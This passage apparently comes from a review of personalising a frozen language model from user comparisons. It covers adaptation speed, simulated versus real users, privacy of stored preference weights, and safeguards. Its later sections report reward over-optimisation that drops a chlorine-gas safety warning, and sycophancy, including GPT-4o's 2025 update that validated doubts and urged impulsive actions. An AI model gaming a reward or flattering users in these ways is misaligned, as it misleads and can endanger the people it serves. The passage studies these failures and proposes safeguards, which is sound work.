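With 64 coordinates describing 20 replies, the cuts rule out less than they do in two dimensions. Some set of weights fits almost any ranking of the 20 replies, so rejecting one reply doesn't rule out any of the others. Finding the best reply with certainty therefore takes 19 comparisons, the same number as comparing the current best reply with each remaining one in turn. In simulations with the margin set to zero, UserAlign took 19 to 21 comparisons on average in the three text tests with 64 coordinates. With a looser margin on the food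 questions, it stopped after 11.4 comparisons on average, and its choice beat the default reply every time.

Pădurean and colleagues also derive a version of their method that allows for careless choices. By their formula, in 64 dimensions it can't rule out any weights until after about 450 comparisons. When they used it to find the best reply to the food questions, it still hadn't finished at the limit of 199 comparisons.

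UserAlign is fast because it treats choices as free of error, but our user makes all three of the choices in the example above only 37% of the time. In the other sessions, at least one choice permanently rules out the true weights. The system will seldom detect the error, because in 64 dimensions some other weights nearly always fit the answers. In a single session, an error may only mean that the user misses one good dinner idea out of 20.

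### The study with 960 people

Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 people online, half for food questions and half for choosing generated images. Half of each group played a briefly described persona, and the rest followed their own taste. Each person compared pairs chosen either by UserAlign or at random, then compared the system's final choice with the model's default reply. The table shows the win rates for people who followed their own taste on food questions.

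| How the system chose | After five comparisons | After ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Weights fitted to random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Random reply from the pool | 43.8% | 43.8% |

Most of the early gain comes from having the user compare any outputs, even randomly chosen pairs. With 120 people in each group, UserAlign's lead over random pairs was about one standard error after five comparisons and nearly two after ten. For images, its lead among people following their own taste was only about three points after 20 comparisons. Participants judged the final choice right after picking between replies from the same pool, so some may have stuck with a reply they had already chosen.

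UserAlign starts over with every question, so even at five comparisons per question, someone who asks ten questions a day would have to make 50 comparisons a day.

### Measured speeds

Few other studies report results after fewer than five comparisons. *P-GenRM* (2026) tests a reward model that judges replies using a handful of a user's earlier choices. On votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, its accuracy in predicting new choices rose from 60% with one earlier choice to 73% with three, and a fourth did not improve it. On the PRISM dataset, its accuracy with three earlier choices was only 65%. Some of this accuracy must come from preferences that nearly everyone shares, so it overstates how much the model learned about each person.

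The following table covers lasting tastes, which the studies tested on new prompts. Results from people come first.

| Method | What it learns | Who gave the feedback | Comparisons | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Weights on learned dimensions | 28 people | 15 | Win rate over default reply | 67% |
| *P-GenRM* | How to judge replies from past pairs | People voting online | 1, 2, 3 | Accuracy on new choices | 60%, 65%, 73% |
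| Shenfeld and colleagues | Weights on learned dimensions | GPT-4o as PRISM participants | 5, 10 | Win rate over unpersonalised reply | 77%, 80% |
| Puech and colleagues | Seven weights, with a shared prior | Simulated students | 24 | Avoidable regret removed | 44–48% |
| Thonet and colleagues | Twenty weights | GPT-4o as eight users | 50, each among four replies | Accuracy among four replies | 75% |
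| Qu and colleagues | A small neural network | GPT-4o with one attribute | 40–60 | Reward model's score | Peak, after a steep rise in the first 20 |
| Kim and colleagues | Weights on attributes | Synthetic personas | 100 | Win rate over unsteered reply | 61–63% |

Finding a good reply to one question is an easier task.

| Method | What it learns | Who gave the feedback | Comparisons | Measure | Result |
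|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pădurean and colleagues | Best of 20 replies | 120 people, own taste | 5, 10 | Win rate over default reply | 79%, 86% |
| Pădurean and colleagues | Best of 20 replies | GPT-4o-mini as personas | About 11 | Win rate over default reply | 100% |
| Mao and colleagues | Best of 400 personas | A language model with a reference text | 10 | Win rate over reply without a persona | 84% |

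The studies used different baselines, judges and frozen models, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Some systems also started with existing data. Mao and colleagues build the personas from the user's history, and Puech and colleagues derive their shared prior from earlier students. For lasting taste, the only win rate judged by real people was measured once, after 15 comparisons, so it doesn't show how much five would have achieved.

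A high win rate can also come from learning what people like in general. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after they first gave their preferences. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. Three of these were a standard model, a model trained further on everyone's preferences, and a personalised model with the same training and a small set of learned inputs for each person. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the model trained on everyone's preferences 4.3 points higher than the standard model, and the personalised model 5.8 points higher than the standard model.

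Pooled training therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain, and a new user could have received that part before making any choices. The fourth model, whose prompt described the user, scored 3.6 points below the standard model, partly because its replies were shorter. These were small open models, and two of the four involved retraining, so the proportions may differ for a frozen model with a learned reward. Still, a test of adaptation speed should use a baseline that already suits people in general.

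### From comparisons to waiting time

The time a user has to wait depends on how often they react:

replies needed = signals needed / share of replies that draw a signal.

If a system needs fifteen feedback signals and users give feedback on one reply in fifty, it needs 750 replies. At ten replies a day, that takes two and a half months. The Google developers clicked thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of turns, and at that rate the system would need about 2,500 turns.

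If a thumbs-up or thumbs-down adds a quarter as much precision as a comparison, the system needs 60 of them to replace 15 comparisons. A user who rates one reply in fifty would give that many over 3,000 replies. Showing two replies for every tenth prompt would be much faster, because a user who always picked one would supply 15 comparisons in 150 prompts, or about two weeks.

A slow start matters less if users' preferences last for years. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences, though people may be inclined to agree with their own words. Fewer than half chose to edit the text, and most changes were small.

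A short opening questionnaire avoids the wait but takes the user some effort. Sessions in the UserAlign study averaged 7.5 minutes for 13 or 23 choices, including the final tests, or roughly 25 seconds per choice. At that rate, fifteen comparisons take about six minutes, but the food replies were only a sentence or so long. Two 150-word replies take over a minute to read, so fifteen such pairs would take nearly 20 minutes.

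A designer using a fixed questionnaire, like the one by Thonet and colleagues, can score the replies in advance and check that they differ on every quality. Every user also judges the same replies, which helps in learning the dimensions shared across users.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that choosing each question based on earlier answers saves more effort. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies a similar idea to screen designs. It treats a new user as a mixture of earlier users and updates the mixture by Bayes' rule after each answer. It then predicts the new user's preferences from the choices of the earlier users most like them.

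People seem willing to answer such questions. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the acceptability of methods that ask for preferences or ratings at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from data such as chat history or demographics. A sensible compromise would be to start with roughly five questions about the qualities on which earlier users differed most, then learn the rest from occasional comparisons.

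### How far simulated users match real ones

Most of the speeds in the tables come from simulated users. Kirk and colleagues tested how well simulated users represent particular people by having GPT-4o simulate each participant from their profile and stated preferences. As a group, the simulated users ranked the four models in nearly the same way as the people did, and the two groups' estimates of the models' strengths had a correlation of at least 0.98.

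Individual twins did much worse. A twin picked its person's favourite of the four models 40.1% of the time after reading that person's conversations, but only 32.3% of the time after holding its own, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. People weren't fully consistent either, ranking their highest-rated model first in 68.8% of trials. A simulation can therefore show which method works better on average, but a system that had learned a twin's preferences perfectly would still predict the person's poorly.

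Some of the twins' habits could also distort measurements of how fast a system adapts. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. For people, the shares were 24.1% and 28.6%. A system that always lists the reply it scores highest first would appear to learn faster from a twin than it does. The twins' conversations were also more alike than the people's. If their tastes are also more alike, tests with simulated users will exaggerate the benefit of sharing data between users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) proposes checking for this by comparing the whole range of behaviour in real and simulated users.

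Simulators based on models newer than GPT-4o also have problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks, all using the same AI agent. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and judgement, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, seldom objected to mistakes and gave more positive feedback than people did. A system that learns from complaints would therefore get different evidence from these simulators than from real customers.

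*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success rates with people in the United States on the hardest tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones, so there is no simple correction for these errors.

A language model can also be poor at judging the final result. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could predict if real users would be satisfied with parts of a personalised research report. Even with six examples and the same background material the users had, the models did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

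The UserAlign study tested simulated users and people on the same kind of food question. The simulated users always gave their most probable answer, which suits a method that assumes error-free choices. They preferred UserAlign's reply to the default 100% of the time after about 11 comparisons, against 89% after ten for people playing a persona and 86% for people following their own taste. But they also preferred random replies to the default more often than people did, 54% of the time against 44%. The gains over a random reply were therefore similar, at 46 points for simulated users, 45 for people playing a persona and 42 for people following their own taste. In this narrow task, simulation exaggerated the final win rate over the default much more than the gain over a random reply. Nobody has compared simulated users with people in this way for lasting taste.

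### A fair test of speed

A fair test would compare methods on the same real people, who would judge the replies by their own taste. Every method would use the same frozen model, candidate replies and default reply, and the same information about the user at the start. Researchers would also need to fix the number of replies each person reads, since choosing among four takes more effort than choosing between two. To separate learning from steering, they could have every method pick from one shared pool of replies, then repeat the test with each method steering the model in its own way.

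Researchers should test the personalised model on new prompts after each user has made 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 comparisons, and again some weeks later without further feedback. The test at zero comparisons shows how much of the performance comes from the prior. At each later test, participants should also judge replies chosen with another person's weights, to show how much of the gain is specific to them. Another useful baseline is a prompt in which the user describes what they want, after spending as long on the description as they would on the comparisons.

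To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 67% and 72%, a study needs about 1,300 independent judgements per method. The 28 volunteers in the study by Shenfeld and colleagues provided about 420 in total. If 200 people each judged ten new prompts for each method, a study would have 2,000 judgements per method at each point, which leaves some margin for similarity among each person's answers.

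## When the user's approval is the wrong target

In the win rates and accuracies so far, a reply counts as better if the user, or a simulated user, prefers it. This measures taste well, but a system that optimises hard enough for approval can write replies that serve the user worse. The learned reward may misjudge what the user wants, or the user may like something that doesn't benefit them.

### How strong steering lowers quality

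The learned reward is an estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. If ten replies are equally good and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the winning score is too high by 0.77 on average, rising to 1.25 with a hundred replies.

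Purely random errors only make the gain from steering smaller than predicted. Steering does harm when the errors favour a particular kind of bad reply. For example, instructions for descaling a kettle with acid should warn against mixing the acid with bleach, which releases chlorine gas. Suppose that omitting the warning lowers the reply's value to the user by 3 points, but the reward measures only brevity, which it weights correctly at 1.5. The frozen model writes three kinds of reply.

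| Reply | Share of replies | Brevity score | Learned reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with the warning | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, with the warning | 20% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shorter, without the warning | 5% | 1.4 | 2.1 | −0.9 |

Best-of-n sampling omits the warning whenever any of the n samples does, because the reply without it scores highest.

| Replies sampled | Chance that the warning is missing | Average learned reward | Average true value |
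|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.88 | −0.04 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.05 | −0.72 |

The learned reward keeps rising, but the true value peaks at five samples and is below zero by twenty. This is over-optimisation.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the same pattern on problems with known answers. A small frozen model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a general reward model picked one. On school mathematics, the share of correct picks peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning problems, the share fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. T-POP's scores also dropped when Qu and colleagues set its steering strength too high.

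Optimising an imperfect reward doesn't always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that overrates every reply by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as best-of-n sampling gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. A reward learned from one person's fifteen choices is much rougher than a general reward model, so true quality may peak early.

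### How approval teaches flattery

A reward that predicts approval perfectly can still be a bad guide, because people also approve of being told that they are right. Suppose our user, whose true warmth weight is 0.5, chooses the warmer of two replies 62% of the time on ordinary questions. When they ask about their own drafts, the warmer reply also tends to praise the draft, and they choose it 88% of the time. If half of the comparisons concern drafts, a single warmth weight fitted to all of them will be about 1.1. The system then over-rewards reassuring replies on every topic, including when the user asks whether a mole that has changed colour needs a doctor.

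Training on user approval contributed to flattery on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

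The usual checks missed the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

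In this case, OpenAI changed the model's parameters for everybody and combined several changes, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. With a frozen model, approval changes only the weights in one user's reward function, and the system can undo the damage by resetting them. But the drift is harder to notice, because testing the shared model won't show that one user's weight on warmth has doubled.

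Users seem to prefer agreeable replies slightly on average and strongly in some cases. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In votes by Chatbot Arena users, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, with ties in the rest. This gap of 8.6 points widened to 23.4 when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In a dataset from annotators recruited across five countries for a study of their values, the gap on such claims was −2.3 points. Live feedback in a chat product probably resembles the Arena votes more closely, since those voters were also judging replies to their own questions.

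Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether rewarding apparently harmless qualities makes a model more agreeable. Claude Opus wrote marking guides for 20 values that the researchers had selected as likely to encourage flattery, and a small model was then trained on each guide. Its rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the guide favoured the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. The largest difference was 6.0 points, for supportiveness. That guide rewarded replies that "validate their views", although the instructions for writing it hadn't mentioned agreement. With 20 randomly chosen values, favouring the value raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. A designer who adds "supportive" to a list of qualities should therefore check which replies the scorer counts as supportive.

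### Whether personalisation raises agreement

Personal information in the prompt often makes models more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. They asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a summary of one person's conversations. The summary raised excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

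Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the profile's content matters, not just its presence.

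The effect is much weaker on examination questions. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that, for eight of nine models in philosophy and seven of nine in law, personalisation made no significant difference to how often the model accepted a user's wrong answer. Models may be less likely to defer to a user on a question with one correct answer than on the user's argument with a flatmate.

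A more agreeable model doesn't necessarily make people more gullible. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions, some had the person's survey answers and some had neither. Afterwards, participants judged the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Those with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. Five days is also a short time for people to form a habit of trusting a chatbot.

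Personalisation can also narrow what users hear about. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined 50 personas with 100 requests for advice and checked which useful options the replies consistently left out. When given profiles and retrieved memories, 13 models did an average of 41.7% worse on this part of the test. Jain and colleagues found that a model's political explanations moved towards a user's views only when it could infer those views from the conversations.

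All of these experiments gave the model text about the user. Weights on brevity and formality contain no opinions to echo, so they should carry less of this risk. A high warmth weight could still favour agreeable replies, and a high brevity weight could favour narrow ones, since two lines about paying off debts have room for fewer options than a page. A designer can measure the effect of warmth by sending the system prompts with known errors in them, setting the warmth weight to 0, 1 and 2, and counting how often the chosen reply corrects the error.

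### What users like and what helps them

A student may prefer a tutor who writes out the full solution but learn more from one who makes them attempt it first. The tutoring benchmark by Puech and colleagues measures which answer a simulated student prefers, not what the student learns, so a high score doesn't show that the system teaches well.

Measuring the benefit takes much more data than measuring preferences. A system could alternate between two teaching styles and test the student a week later. It would need about 350 test answers for each style to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% correct answers. At ten answers a week, one student would take more than a year to supply enough for both styles. The system would have to pool results across students to learn which styles usually teach best, then use each student's preferences to choose among those that teach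 about equally well.

Ratings can also rise without any sign that the user is better off. In a five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants found their chatbot more useful and felt closer to it with each session, whether or not it was personalised. But those with the memory-based or unpersonalised chatbot became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. A system that learned only from ratings would register the higher ratings and miss this decline.

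For most questions of style, however, the user's approval is the right target, because the benefit of a style is that the user likes it. If someone wants two-line answers, nobody is better placed to decide how long their answers should be. Overruling them would only replace their taste with that of the people who labelled the training data.

A quality is no longer purely stylistic when changing it alters what the reader believes or does. Changing the formality of a response rarely has this effect. But making a response shorter can remove a warning, making it warmer can soften a correction so much that the reader misses it, and making it more direct can turn "this is probably the cause" into "this is the cause". The same edit can be harmless for one reader and dangerous for another. A chemist who has often seen the warning that bleach can release chlorine gas may reasonably want it left out.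 The chemist should be able to request this explicitly, because a preference for short emails is no evidence that a user knows about the danger.

### What each safeguard prevents and misses

Restricting the reward to stylistic qualities keeps the system from learning directly that a user enjoys praise or wants a particular political slant. But a stylistic score can still depend on what a reply says. A designer can check for this by writing pairs of equally friendly replies, one that corrects the user and one that agrees, and seeing whether the scorer rates them as equally warm.

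Accuracy and safety should then be fixed limits, so that the system discards any reply that fails a check before it compares styles. This is safer than giving accuracy and safety large weights. If a missing warning subtracts 3 points and brevity has a weight of 1.5, a reply without the warning still wins if it is more than two units shorter. Brevity can't outweigh a fixed limit, but the limit depends on how reliably the checker catches failures. In the kettle example, a checker that catches nine in ten missing warnings cuts the failure rate from 40% to 5% with ten samples, but with fifty samples the rate is still 22%. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves that strong selection can make even very rare checking errors likely to reach the user. If every candidate fails, the system should write a new reply instead of returning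 the least bad one.

Preserving a range of views needs a different kind of check. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends bounded personalisation with explicit diversity constraints. For advice, a system could require each candidate reply to mention several reasonable options, then prefer the shortest reply that does. This protects against missing options, but a reply can still list four options and present three of them unfairly.

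Capping the weights prevents a run of unusual clicks from dominating every reply. How much a cap helps depends on the steering method. If steering follows the e^(r/β) target with β = 1, capping the brevity weight at 1.0 lowers the share of replies missing the warning from 20% to 14%. With best-of-n, the cap would change nothing in the kettle example, because the order of the rewards stays the same.

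Best-of-n needs a cap on the number of samples. With four samples, the average true value is 0.58, almost at its peak, but the warning is still missing 19% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues find the best setting by comparing the learned reward with true-quality scores for a set of replies. A stronger model can supply those scores. But one setting can't suit every user and prompt, and if the reward is misleading from the start, it's best not to optimise for it at all.

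Steering less when the system is uncertain especially protects new users. The system can compare each candidate with the frozen model's default reply and subtract one standard deviation from the predicted improvement. After ten choices about length alone, a reply that is one unit briefer scores 1.63 − 0.65 = 0.98. A warmer reply scores 0 − 1 = −1, so the system keeps the default level of warmth. It shouldn't apply the penalty to comparisons meant for learning, because those need replies it is uncertain about.

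This penalty misses anything outside the list of qualities. After hundreds of choices, little uncertainty remains about brevity, but the reward still doesn't cover the bleach warning. Yu, Wu and Block use a broader penalty that lowers the score of any reply unlike the model's typical ones. When choosing among 512 answers, this penalty raised accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 81.1%. It also raised accuracy on the harder reasoning problems from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer gave 22.1%. The broader penalty could also work against a user with unusual tastes.

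Showing users their weights lets them correct mistakes that no automatic check would detect, such as a preference for long replies that the system inferred while the user was helping a colleague. A reset button removes accumulated drift by returning the weights to the shared starting point. Neither helps a user who enjoys being flattered and sees nothing wrong with a high warmth weight. Showing two sample replies, one with the current weights and one with the starting weights, would help because few people can tell what a warmth weight of 1.1 does to a text.

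### What the stored weights reveal

A few weights reveal less than a written profile, but they aren't anonymous. Suppose users' weights on eight unrelated qualities each have a standard deviation of 1. Knowing each weight to within about 0.45 would let the system separate people into roughly 600 kinds. Knowing each to within 0.1 would raise that to about 100 million, enough to help link two accounts belonging to the same person. The weights may also hint at other facts. For example, someone who wants simple words and no proverbs may be writing in a second language. A designer could test for such leaks by trying to predict consenting users' age, native language or health from their weights.

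Written profiles can state such facts outright. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved in its memory. Eighty people in the United States and Europe had obtained their records under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and donated them. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in making career decisions.

GPT-4o labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% as containing psychological information such as desires, intentions or emotions. For 35% of the participants, ChatGPT had saved something about their health, although OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive data unless the user asks. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

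Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries, and ChatGPT saved the other 96% on its own. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that were worded differently. Users can delete an entry only if they know it exists.

A user can read a written fact such as "has a fear of failure" and object to it, but nobody can tell from a list of eight weights what someone else might infer from them. Weights also lose their privacy advantage if the system keeps old replies for rescoring, because those replies may quote the user's medical questions or letters. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of replies for a few weeks, then only their quality scores, and to save written facts only when the user asks.
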